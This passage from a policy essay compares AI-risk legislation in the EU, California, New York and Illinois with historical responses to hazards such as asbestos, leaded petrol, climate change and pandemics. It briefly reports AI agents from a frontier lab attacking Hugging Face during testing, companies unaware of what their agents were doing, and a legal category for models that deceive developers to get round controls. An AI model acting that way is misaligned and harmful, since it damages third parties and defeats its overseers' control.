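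Lawyers also dispute whether the AI Act applies to the summer's incidents. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points out that the Act excludes models used only for research and development before they are put on the market. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and one of the two models involved had not been released. In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official says the rules do not apply during testing but start to apply if a model gets out and affects the EU market.

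Article 55 of the act supports the Commission's position, because it requires developers to assess risks that may come from a model's development as well as its use. But that duty applies only to providers of models the act covers, and the exclusion takes unreleased research models out of the definition. If a court sided with the lawyers, European law would not cover accidents inside a laboratory until the laboratory released the model. People who fear a loss of control worry most about those accidents.

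In July 2026 the EU also amended the act, which many people read as a retreat. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in recruitment, credit scoring and policing, will now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and those for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Legislators blamed late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

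The delay barely affects the duties discussed here and does not change those for general-purpose models, so it is poor evidence that Europe has stopped heeding warnings about catastrophe. It does matter for critical infrastructure, which is on the high-risk list, because a failure there could hurt many people at once. It also shows that legislators can postpone dates set in law, although this time they chose fixed dates that do not depend on the standards being ready.

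### Three American states

California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. Its heavier duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The full text is in AGORA, a database of AI laws, as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

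California's law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. When they release a model, they must publish a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. About every three months, they must also send the state's emergency office a summary of the risks from models they use internally. California therefore oversees models used inside companies in a way that Europe may not. The law also forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and requires developers to report critical safety incidents.

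The attorney general enforces SB 53, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). A large developer that breaks the law faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. The California State Assembly reports that an earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, and Steptoe notes that initial proposals would also have required outside audits and a "kill switch". For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, $1 million is 0.2% of revenue, while the European maximum is about $15 million. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the European maximum rises to $600 million and California's stays at $1 million per violation.

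The first big test came on November 16, when California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. He alleged that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because the company had tested dangerous models in a flawed environment (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). That allegation is close to Bazerman's idea of a predictable surprise. Bonta pointed out that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for almost a decade, and he called the attack one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI replied that he was singling it out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

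Bonta accused OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and of breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law. Neither news report mentions a claim under SB 53, which may be hard to use because of how it defines reportable incidents. Most kinds require death, injury, or harm on the scale of a catastrophe, a term SB 53 defines much as the FRONTIER Act does. According to the Assembly's analysis, legislators narrowed several kinds to events that actually cause harm.

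One other kind of incident might fit, in which a model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A prosecutor would have to prove each of these elements. A claim about misleading statements might be easier to prove, since Bonta alleges that OpenAI had assured the public its testing was under strict control. But SB 53 exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time.

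California responded to its first AI warning shot with a lawsuit that relied on legal tools far older than AI, which is awkward for the view that governments responded early. The lawsuit still shows that a public authority can act without waiting for a new law, and it is the most forceful government action so far against a frontier developer over a loss of control. No court has ruled on it yet.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so nobody has enforced it yet. Like California's SB 53, it covers frontier-model developers with revenue above $500 million and requires them to publish and follow a safety framework. It gives them 72 hours to report an incident, while SB 53 usually allows 15 days, and it creates an office to oversee them. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Legislators removed a clause from the original bill that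 would have banned the release of a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

Illinois's SB 315 includes an annual outside audit, which California left out. The audits do not start until 2028, so it is too early to know how thorough they will be.

The table summarises how far each measure had got by early December 2026.

| Measure | What happens to a developer that refuses | Step |
|---|---|---|
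| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Nothing | 1, noticed |
| British and American safety institutes, from November 2023 | Nothing, since testing is voluntary | 2, studied |
| Seoul commitments and safety frameworks, 2023–2025 | Criticism | 3, promised |
| EU duties for general-purpose models, August 2025 | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, and possible withdrawal of the model | 4, with the first moves towards 5 |
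| California's SB 53, January 2026 | Up to $1 million per violation | 4, with no reported penalty |
| New York's RAISE Act, January 2027 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | 4, but not yet in force |
| Illinois's SB 315, audits from 2028 | Too early to observe | 4, with audits still to begin |

### From warning to binding law

Whether this response was quick depends almost entirely on the starting date chosen. The end date here is 2 August 2025, when the EU's duties for the most capable models began to apply.

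| Starting point | Time until binding duties | Time until the Commission could enforce them |
|---|---|---|
| Wiener's article in *Science*, 1960 | 65 years | 66 years |
| Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, 2014 | 11 years | 12 years |
| The extinction statement, May 2023 | 2 years and 2 months | 3 years and 2 months |

Britain introduced its first rules for asbestos factories in 1931, 33 years after its inspectors reported the harm. The response to AI took about twice as long if counted from 1960, a third as long if counted from 2014, and about a fifteenth as long if counted from 2023. The same law can therefore look very late or very early, depending on the starting year.

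The 1960 starting date is hard to defend, because legislators then would have had no dangerous machines to regulate and no proposal to vote on. The 2014 date is better, because Altman asked governments for regulation the next year. Measured from his request, the lag is about ten years.

Counting from 2023 makes the legislators look faster than they were. The Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, chiefly to deal with ordinary harms such as biased hiring software, and legislators added the duties for general-purpose models during the negotiations. They already had a bill in progress when the heads of the AI companies issued their warning or, in Kingdon's terms, a solution at hand when the policy window opened. A government without such a bill would probably have taken longer, and most governments still have no such law.

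The delay in responding to asbestos is counted from when workers fell sick, so none of the three dates makes a fair comparison. The nearest equivalent for a loss of control over AI is the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. The EU's duties had been in force for 11 months by then, so they came before the first serious incident. This is the strongest figure in support of the early-response view, and hardly any past danger could match it.

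The speed with which legislators acted after the warning is good evidence about whether they are to blame. It is weaker evidence about safety, because people are protected only if adequate rules arrive before the catastrophe. All these laws are early if the danger is decades away, but a rule from 2028 is too late if Amodei is right about what a swarm of agents might do by September 2027.

### Disclosure and limits

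The laws are also weaker than their early dates suggest. They mostly require disclosure, through published frameworks, risk summaries and incident reports. No law in Europe or the three states forbids companies to train models above a certain level of capability, or requires them to get permission first. SB 53 requires a developer to comply with its own framework, but the developer decides how strict the framework is, so a company with a vague one has less to comply with.

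Europe's duty to reduce systemic risks and its power to withdraw a model are exceptions, but even there the strictest duties depend on what companies report about themselves. Three European organisations, supported by Stuart Russell, made this complaint in an open letter that Uuk summarises. They want the AI Office to be able to check companies' claims about test results and computing power, and to use all its powers, including fines and removing models from the market.

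European legislators are willing to ban AI systems. On 2 December 2026 a ban took effect on those that make sexual images of people without their consent, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover (The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026)). Those systems already had many victims. So far, the EU has banned AI systems for harms people can see and required only assessments and reports where the catastrophe is still hypothetical. That is a reasonable way to treat an uncertain danger, but it is also how governments have usually acted.

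Defenders of the laws reply that stronger rules usually begin with disclosure. Regulators who know little about a technology are likely to write bad limits, and they can learn from companies' reports what to limit. Disclosure is one way out of Collingridge's dilemma, because it informs regulators while the technology is still easy to control. American drug law developed this way. In 1906 Congress required makers of medicines to name certain dangerous ingredients on the label, and in 1938 it required them to show that a new drug was safe before selling it.

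There are signs of the same development in AI. The California legislature noted in SB 53 that the main developers had voluntarily adopted frameworks but reported inconsistently, so it made frameworks compulsory. A promise made in 2023 became a legal duty just over two years later. Officials must also review the law's main definitions every year. In 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two more bills to strengthen safeguards and ordered research into a kill switch, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. Legislators had left a kill switch out of the 2025 law. In Europe, the Commission can turn a developer's offer to reduce a risk into a binding commitment.

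The history of drug law is less comforting in its details, because Congress took 32 years to move from rules on labels to requiring proof of safety, and acted only after a medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people. Disclosure can also take the place of stronger rules. When Congress required health warnings on cigarette packets in 1965, it also stopped the states from requiring them in cigarette advertisements. The defenders are probably right that disclosure tends to come first, but they still need a reason to think the next step will come in time. The best reason so far is that California took some further steps within months of an incident that served as a warning but killed nobody.

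Disclosure is also limited by what a company knows. In July EU officials said OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about the incidents before the public heard, Euronext reports. By November Virkkunen said that she did not have the full picture, that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and that companies were sometimes unaware of what their own agents were doing. Enough inspectors could find some of what the companies miss. Earlier in 2026 the AI Office had 140 staff, 40 of them working on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies in the United States, China and Europe.

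## Past dangers that were foreseen and left alone

People who accuse governments of repeating an old mistake with AI usually have asbestos, leaded petrol, climate change or pandemics in mind. These cases became famous because they ended badly, so they are weak evidence of how often warnings prove right. They are more useful for learning what people knew when they gave the warnings, how long binding rules took, what harm the delay did, and which obstacle delayed action most.

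### Asbestos

In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of the first women to work as a factory inspector in Britain, listed asbestos work among four dusty trades that were injuring workers. Doctors had blamed the dust for damaged lungs, and a government medical inspector who examined it under a microscope saw jagged particles like glass. Gee and Greenberg write in *Asbestos*, a chapter in the European Environment Agency's collection of cases, that officials ignored her report although nobody had refuted it.

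Deane's evidence was good enough to justify an investigation, but not yet a ban. She wrote that only reliable statistics on deaths would prove the harm, and that inspectors had no time to gather them. In 1906 a London hospital doctor told a government inquiry about a patient who claimed to be the only survivor of ten people in his workroom. Nobody checked the claim. The inquiry left asbestos off its list of industrial diseases, perhaps because the doctor added that factories were now taking more trouble over dust. Insurers in the United States and Canada needed less proof, and by 1918 they were refusing to cover asbestos workers.

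The British government eventually ordered a survey, for which two inspectors studied 363 workers. They reported in 1930 that 66% of those with at least 20 years in the trade had asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, while nobody with less than four years had it. Britain introduced the world's first rules on asbestos dust a year later. Uncertainty was therefore the main obstacle until 1930, but officials could have reduced it decades earlier by paying for a similar survey. Bartrip's *Too little too late* notes that historians broadly agree regulation came long after people understood the hazards.

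The 1931 rules achieved little. They covered only parts of manufacturing and left out insulation workers and other users, who often breathed more dust. Inspectors brought two prosecutions in the next 37 years. According to *Thirty years on the asbestos frontline*, a history by the campaign group International Ban Asbestos Secretariat, the chairman of Turner & Newall, a large British producer, told shareholders in 1938 that the directors had learned of the danger only in "comparatively recent years". Prospect reports that during the Second World War the government needed asbestos so badly for ships and armaments that it temporarily took over the company.

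Evidence of cancer made little difference at first. In 1953 Turner Brothers, part of the same group, asked the epidemiologist Richard Doll to study its workers. He found that those with 20 or more years of exposure had ten times the normal risk of lung cancer, and published the result in 1955 although the directors tried to suppress it. In 1960 researchers in South Africa reported 47 cases of mesothelioma, a rare cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen. 45 of the patients had been exposed to asbestos, some by playing on waste dumps as children.

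Mesothelioma appears, on average, about 40 years after first exposure to asbestos. Factory owners could therefore always argue that the sick had breathed the thick dust of earlier years and that conditions were now safe, and nobody could disprove the second claim for another few decades.

Television did more than research to tighten the asbestos rules. A 1982 documentary followed Alice Jefferson, a 47-year-old who had developed mesothelioma after working at an asbestos plant for a few months. The government responded by carrying out recommendations its own committee had made three years earlier. *Asbestos* (Murray, 1990), a medical journal article, still argued that the mineral was useful to society if properly controlled. Britain banned all asbestos in 1999, and the EU gave its members until 2005 to do the same.

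The Netherlands banned asbestos in 1993, although experts had accepted the evidence linking it to mesothelioma by 1965. A Dutch study estimated that a ban in 1965 would have spared about 34,000 of the 52,600 victims expected by 2030, or roughly 1,200 people for each year of delay. Greenpeace commissioned the study, though the total of 52,600 came from a Dutch ministry.

After 1931 the main obstacle was a lack of political will. Officials accepted the evidence and had a rule they could have enforced or extended, but when they did so depended more on scandal than on research. The industry's resistance made it easier for them to wait.

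### Leaded petrol

Of the four cases, lead in petrol has the most in common with AI, because experts predicted harm to the public when the only known victims were factory workers. In 1921 Thomas Midgley, a chemist at General Motors, discovered that adding tetraethyl lead to petrol stopped engines from knocking. The next year Mansfield Clark, a professor of chemistry, warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would linger in busy streets. The surgeon general asked General Motors about this, and Midgley replied that the company had considered the question seriously, "although no actual experimental data has been taken" (quoted in Needleman and Gee, *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*).

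By 1925 about a dozen workers at the plants that made the lead additive for petrol had died, some of them after hallucinations and paranoia. New York State banned sales, and the surgeon general called a conference. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that the poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public or the government noticed. Doctors already knew that lead builds up in the body, but nobody had good data on how much people would absorb from exhaust fumes. The industry replied that the dead workers had been careless, that there was no sign of harm to the public, and that America's progress depended on the fuel.

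The conference lasted less than seven hours, and no one there discussed the alternatives to lead, although the surgeon general had intended them to. Midgley knew of at least one. In 1921 he had driven to a meeting of engineers in a car running on petrol blended with 30% alcohol, and he praised how cleanly the blend burned. He thought American farm waste could supply enough alcohol for the country's vehicles, though at a cost of two dollars a gallon. After General Motors had invested in lead, he denied that any alternative existed.

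An expert committee then spent seven months studying 252 drivers, garage staff and factory workers. It found no good grounds for a ban, but it warned that longer exposure might cause slow poisoning and urged the government to continue the research. The government did not, and for the next 40 years General Motors and the Ethyl Corporation, which made the additive, funded and conducted all the studies.

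*Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*, a systematic review, says that the warnings of the 1920s went unheeded. That is slightly too harsh, because the government considered them and gave reasons for its decision. But nobody had to revisit those reasons as evidence accumulated, and the government's refusal turned into neglect. In 1926 the Public Health Service also recommended a voluntary limit on the amount of lead per gallon. Ethyl agreed at once, which relieved the government of pressure to write a binding limit.

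Robert Kehoe, the industry's leading toxicologist, found lead in everyone he tested, even farmers in a remote Mexican village, and concluded that such amounts were natural and harmless. The geochemist Clair Patterson challenged him in 1965. Patterson and his colleagues used ice cores and ancient remains to show that modern people carried hundreds of times as much lead as their pre-industrial ancestors. Representatives of Ethyl offered Patterson research money in the hope of more favourable results. He refused, and soon lost his contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute.

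Commercial incentives explain most of the delay, since the United States began to act only when those incentives changed. In 1970 General Motors, which had sold Ethyl eight years earlier, announced that it would fit new cars with catalytic converters to comply with the Clean Air Act. Lead ruins the platinum in a converter, so the company now wanted lead removed from gasoline. In 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency ordered a gradual reduction, and Ethyl and DuPont fought the order in court until they lost.

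In 1971, the German and British governments both decided, on scientific advice, to reduce the lead in petrol. Germany reached a limit of 0.15 grams per litre in 1976, but Britain, which had Europe's largest factory for lead additives, did not decide on that limit until 1981. The factory may not be the only reason for Britain's delay, but both countries had the same evidence, so a lack of evidence cannot explain it.

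Nearly 80% of young American children surveyed between 1976 and 1980 had more than 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, according to *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century*. American health authorities now use 3.5 micrograms as the level for intervention. *Childhood Lead‐Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At‐Risk Housing Nationwide* cites an estimate by McFarland and colleagues that leaded petrol lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of about 824 million points, or about 2.6 points each on average.

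Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol, stopped in July 2021. The UN Environment Programme's statement *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021) says that ending its use prevents more than 1.2 million premature deaths and saves $2.45 trillion a year. East Coast Radio's *Leaded petrol runs out of gas, century after first warnings* reports that the dollar figure comes from one 2010 study led by scientists at California State University. That was almost 4% of world output at the time, which is a lot to attribute to a fuel additive, so the true saving may well be smaller.

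### Climate change

In *Restoring the Quality of Our Environment* (1965), President Lyndon Johnson's science advisers told him that burning fossil fuels would increase the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere by about 25% by 2000, and that this might be enough to change the climate measurably, perhaps markedly. The actual increase was about 15%. The advisers had basic physics and several years of accurate measurements, but could not point to any harm that had already occurred. They discussed scattering reflective particles over the oceans as a remedy, but did not suggest burning less coal or oil. Since Johnson had no proposal to cut emissions before him, the advice of 1965 is better evidence of foresight than of neglect.

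The case for action was much stronger by 1979, when a National Academy of Sciences panel under the meteorologist Jule Charney reviewed the available climate models. It concluded that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would warm the planet by about 3°C, with a probable range of 1.5°C to 4.5°C. The foreword to its report warned that a wait-and-see policy might mean waiting until it was too late. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) still gave 3°C as its best estimate, with a narrower range. A government that had acted on the panel's 1979 estimate would have had little reason to change course over the next 40 years.

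Scientists at the oil company Exxon reached similar conclusions. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) compared the company's forecasts from 1977 to 2003 with later temperatures. Between 63% and 83% of the forecasts were accurate, depending on the method of comparison. The study also gave each forecast a skill score, on which 100% is a perfect match and zero is no better than assuming temperatures would not change. Exxon's forecasts averaged 72%, while those the NASA scientist James Hansen published in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%.

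Yet the company paid newspapers to print articles that questioned the science. In an earlier study, Supran and Oreskes (2017) looked at documents in which Exxon took a position on the cause of global warming. The company accepted that people were warming the planet in about four-fifths of its internal documents, but expressed doubt in about four-fifths of its paid articles in the *New York Times*. ExxonMobil denies that it misled the public. Its scientists had also published much of their research, so governments did not depend on the company for the facts. But the paid articles gave politicians who wanted to wait a reason to do so.

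Finland introduced a carbon tax in 1990. The Kyoto Protocol, which set the first binding international limits on emissions, took effect in 2005, 26 years after Charney's report, and the United States never ratified it. According to the IPCC, people emitted about 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between 1990 and 2019, or 42% of the total since 1850. Each 1,000 billion tonnes causes about 0.45°C of warming. Halving emissions over those three decades would have avoided a little over 0.2°C.

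In 1979 coal and oil had no cheap substitute, and most of the benefit of burning less would have gone to other countries and later generations. Even without opposition from oil companies, politicians would have had to raise their own voters' energy bills to help people who could not vote for them. The main obstacle was probably a lack of political will, though commercial interests contributed a lot to it.

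### Pandemics

SARS, a respiratory disease caused by a coronavirus, killed 774 people before health authorities contained it in 2003. Governments responded in 2005 by revising the International Health Regulations, which since 2007 have obliged countries to build the capacity to detect and report outbreaks. But nobody could penalise countries that didn't, and by 2014 only about a third of countries told the World Health Organization (WHO) that they had complied. The WHO learned of an Ebola outbreak in West Africa in March 2014 but did not declare an international emergency until August. The epidemic killed more than 11,000 people. Governments added no new binding agreement afterwards.

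In September 2019 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, which the WHO and the World Bank had set up, published *A World at Risk*. It warned that a fast-moving respiratory pandemic could kill 50 to 80 million people and wipe out nearly 5% of the world economy. It also described a cycle of panic and neglect, in which governments spend money during an outbreak and lose interest when it ends. Doctors in Wuhan noticed the first cases of Covid-19 about three months later.

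The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found in July 2024 that the government had prepared for the wrong disease, influenza, had relied on an outdated strategy from 2011, and had planned more to cope with the effects of a pandemic than to stop it from spreading. Planning for a possible no-deal exit from the EU had also drawn staff away from pandemic planning. A 2016 exercise called Cygnus had already revealed many of the weaknesses, but according to the National Audit Office, departments had fully addressed only 8 of its 22 lessons by June 2020.

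The WHO estimates that the pandemic caused 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, though nobody knows how many of them better preparation would have prevented. In May 2025, after more than three years of talks, WHO members adopted a pandemic agreement. The United States had left the talks before they ended. The agreement leaves the hardest question, how to share dangerous germs and the vaccines developed from them, to an annex. It needs 60 ratifications to take effect and gives the WHO no power to impose policies on a country.

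No industry campaigned against pandemic preparedness, and hardly anyone disputed the danger, so a lack of political will is the most likely explanation for the delay. South Korea's experience supports this. It changed its laws after a 2015 outbreak of MERS, a disease related to COVID-19, and was able to test people widely in early 2020. Other governments had access to the same evidence but had not faced the same alarm at home.

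### What recurs

The table shows how many years passed in each of the four cases between the first warning and the first lasting binding rule, even if that rule was weak.

| | Asbestos | Leaded petrol | Climate change | Pandemics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First informed warning | 1898 | 1922 | 1965 | 2003 |
| Evidence at the time | Sick workers, but no survey | A known poison, but no data on the public | Physics and measurements, but no victims | An outbreak with 774 deaths |
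| First lasting binding rule | 1931, Britain | 1972, Germany | 1990, Finnish tax; 2005, Kyoto Protocol | 2007, revised health regulations |
| Years from warning to rule | 33 | 50 | 25 or 40 | 4 |
| Cost of the delay | 34,000 victims in the Netherlands | Much of the 824 million IQ points lost in the US | About 0.2°C, if emissions could have been halved | An unknown share of 14.9 million deaths |
| Main obstacle | Uncertainty until 1930, then political will | Commercial incentives | Political will, weakened by industry | Political will |

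People usually had enough evidence to justify some measure long before anyone took one. The European Environment Agency came to the same conclusion about nine health hazards, including leaded petrol. The measure that the evidence justified changed over time. For asbestos, it was a survey in 1898 and strict limits on dust by 1930. With both asbestos and lead, officials did not fund research that was cheap compared with the harm, and then treated the lack of results as a reason to wait.

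In three of the cases, an industry tried to sustain doubt about the danger, as tobacco companies also did. Asbestos companies tried to suppress unfavourable results, the makers of leaded petrol controlled nearly all the research for 40 years, and Exxon bought space in newspapers. Pandemics are the exception, because governments neglected that danger without an industry encouraging them to.

The harm fell mostly on people with little influence. Turner Brothers paid the widows of some asbestos workers £1 a week, a rate barely changed since the 1930s, while its annual profits rose to almost £9 million in 1965. Lead did most harm to young children. Most rich countries had banned leaded petrol by the 1980s, but 117 countries, nearly all of them poorer, were still using it in 2002, according to UNEP. Much of the harm from climate change will fall on people not yet born.

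### How far AI fits the pattern

AI shares some of these features. Frontier developers hold much of the evidence about their own models, as Ethyl and General Motors did about lead, and these developers answered early warnings with limits they set themselves. A catastrophe would also harm people who have no say in what a company builds. But outside researchers already test frontier models, and governments pay some of them. By contrast, American researchers received no significant federal money to study lead in children until 1970, 45 years after the surgeon general's conference.

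The lack of victims clearly distinguishes AI from asbestos, but only partly from leaded petrol in 1925, and not at all from climate change in 1979, when nobody could point to a person whom global warming had killed. The lack of an agreed model is a stronger argument for the unproven-risk view. Charney's panel could give a range for warming whose top was three times its bottom, while experts' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe run from almost zero to near certainty. Only fairly cheap precautions make sense across that whole range. The history of asbestos and lead suggests that one of them should be independent research, with a duty to reconsider the decision once the results are in.

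AI also develops much faster than these older dangers did. Asbestos took decades to cause mesothelioma, whereas the public learned within weeks that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. People may therefore learn more quickly from AI's early failures, provided those failures are small enough to recover from. But even the fastest response in the table took four years, far longer than the 6 to 12 months in Amodei's warning about a swarm of agents.

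Bans did not remove the asbestos already in buildings or the lead already in soil. Similarly, a developer cannot recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, though it can switch off a model that runs only on its own computers.

The clearest contrast between leaded petrol and AI is in the producers' attitude to the danger. The makers of leaded petrol chose the name "Ethyl" so that the word "lead" would not alarm customers, whereas the heads of the leading AI companies signed a public statement about extinction. Their openness may save governments decades of argument over whether the danger deserves attention, but it does not guarantee regulation. Needleman and Gee describe an older case in which a producer asked for regulation. In the 1830s Josiah Wedgwood, a pottery manufacturer concerned about lead poisoning in his factories, asked the British government to extend its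 new factory law to potteries, so that less scrupulous competitors would have to protect their workers too. Other manufacturers objected, and the controls on lead took about 30 years to arrive.

Restricting AI may mean giving up more than restricting lead or asbestos did. American refineries were using mineral wool instead of asbestos for insulation in the 1940s, and removing lead from petrol seems to have cost the German economy very little, despite forecasts to the contrary. Nobody has a comparable substitute for the most capable general-purpose AI models, so limiting capability would mean losing some of their benefits. This is a good argument against a ban, but not against audits and emergency plans, which do not require a substitute.

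AI executives also have a personal reason to be careful that the directors of an asbestos company mostly lacked, because they would die in an extinction along with everyone else. That reason is weaker for a smaller catastrophe, such as a cyberattack that costs other companies $100 billion and leaves the developer in business. A developer that does not have to pay for such damage has much the same incentives as Turner Brothers had.

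## Past warnings that were acted on or proved false

Lists of ignored dangers such as asbestos and leaded petrol leave out warnings that proved wrong. They also leave out correct warnings that people acted on, so they make governments look more negligent than they are.

### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published the hypothesis that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, could deplete the ozone layer. CFCs are so stable that they reach the stratosphere intact, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine, which destroys ozone. The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet light, so a thinner layer would mean more skin cancer and cataracts.

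The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, four years after the warning and before anyone had observed any damage, but the chemical industry delayed wider limits for about a decade. In 1985 British scientists reported that a hole was opening in the ozone layer over Antarctica every spring. In 1987, shortly before scientists confirmed that CFCs were causing the hole, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs.

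The ozone hole made the danger vivid, but much of the groundwork for a treaty already existed. The UN Environment Programme had been running talks for years, and its head, Mostafa Tolba, brokered the compromises. George Shultz, the American secretary of state, found the science convincing and pressed for a strong treaty within an administration that generally disliked regulation.

DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had fought regulation since the 1970s but supported international limits in 1986. It knew how to make substitutes, but they cost more, so few customers would buy them while CFCs were available. A treaty would create a market for the substitutes and stop rivals from undercutting DuPont with CFCs.

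Governments have since tightened the protocol several times. Every country has ratified it, and the world has phased out 98% of ozone-depleting substances compared with 1990. CHE (2013), an American environmental health network, cites a UN estimate that action since 1987 prevents 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cases of cataract.

This is the best example of governments acting on a theoretical danger. Even so, the treaty took 13 years and needed both a visible warning of the danger and a large producer that stood to gain.

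### Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. It released very little radiation, but about 140,000 people temporarily left the area. American regulators tightened operator training and emergency planning, and the industry set up a body to inspect member companies' plants. Other governments studied the accident but did not agree on a treaty.

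On 26 April 1986, a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, and spread fallout across Europe. The Soviet government admitted the accident only after workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation two days later. Within five months, members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted two conventions. One requires a country to warn others of an accident whose radiation may cross a border, and the other sets out how countries request and give help.

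The IAEA could work this fast because both sides in the Cold War already belonged to it and its staff included nuclear experts and treaty lawyers. It had also published voluntary guidelines on both subjects in 1984 and 1985, so the negotiators had existing text to start from.

The conventions covered the easiest part of the problem, since neither set a safety standard for reactors. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, which had the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl, governments agreed only on a non-binding action plan.

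### A moratorium in biology

Scientists have sometimes paused their own work. In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice genes from one organism into another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut, but he postponed the experiment when colleagues objected. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to defer certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance. As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied.

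The moratorium lasted about seven months. In February 1975 roughly 140 scientists met at Asilomar and replaced it with safeguards that were stricter for riskier experiments. The most worrying experiments required a more secure laboratory and bacteria too weak to survive outside it. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health made similar rules a condition of its grants, then relaxed them over the following years as the work proved safer than people had feared.

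By the strict definition, this was probably a false alarm, but it only delayed some experiments by months, and the rules were easy to loosen as evidence came in.

The 2023 pause letter called for a similar delay, but none followed. Berg's group was in a stronger position because its members were doing the experiments themselves, only a few laboratories had mastered the technique, and most of those laboratories depended on public grants. Also, no company was yet selling anything made with the technique.

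### The year 2000

Programmers had long stored years as two digits to save memory, so many computers would treat 2000 as 1900. Bob Bemer, an American programmer, warned about this in 1971, but most organisations did little until the 1990s. By common estimates, governments and companies then spent at least $300 billion on repairs. On 1 January 2000, hardly anything important failed.

People still disagree about whether the repairs were needed. Sceptics point out that Italy, South Korea and other countries started late, spent far less and also had few serious failures. Defenders reply that those countries depended less on old custom-built systems, and that software companies had already fixed the products they sold there. Some missed faults did cause harm. A hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received incorrect results from a test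 for Down's syndrome.

Both sides are probably right in part. The fault was real, and anyone could confirm it by setting a computer's clock forward. It is less certain how far the failures would have spread, and whether it would have been cheaper to repair minor systems after they broke. According to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*, the European Environment Agency once considered the episode as a possible false alarm for later study.

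Warnings about AI are harder to check than this one was, because no test of them is as simple as changing a clock.

### Swine flu in 1976

The United States reacted much faster to a suspected pandemic, and the danger turned out not to exist. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of influenza, and one died. The strain resembled the virus behind the pandemic of 1918–1919, which had killed at least 40 million people. Hansen and Tickner explain in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* that the outbreak also fitted several theories of the time about when epidemics return. Every previous new strain on record had caused a major epidemic.

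In March the government's vaccine advisers recommended mass vaccination, and a meeting of leading experts backed it unanimously. President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole population, and said he would rather "gamble on the side of caution". The pandemic never came, but about 40 million people were vaccinated before officials suspended the campaign in December because the vaccine appeared to cause Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. The disease affected about one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million others.

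The decision was more reasonable than its outcome suggests. A pandemic in 1957 had killed about 70,000 Americans and cost the country $7 billion. Suppose vaccination would have prevented half of such a loss. The campaign was then worth its price if the chance of a pandemic was above

$135 million ÷ (0.5 × $7 billion) ≈ 4%.

Lawsuits and other expenses raised the total to about $225 million, which puts the threshold at roughly 6%. A probability above 6% was easy to defend given what experts believed in March.

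Officials handled the alternatives less well. One adviser suggested making the vaccine but storing it until signs of a pandemic were clearer. The director of the Center for Disease Control and a few others discussed this during a break and rejected it because distributing the vaccine would take too long. In 1957, only about a quarter of the doses had reached people before the main outbreaks. The objection was serious, but the committee never properly debated it. British researchers later gave the virus to six volunteers, four of whom had only minor symptoms, but the campaign went ahead.

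Stockpiling the vaccine would have cost nearly as much but injured nobody in a year without a pandemic. The mistake was to treat making the vaccine and injecting it as a single decision. Governments can similarly prepare emergency powers and safeguards for AI before deciding whether to use them.

### The 88 alleged false alarms

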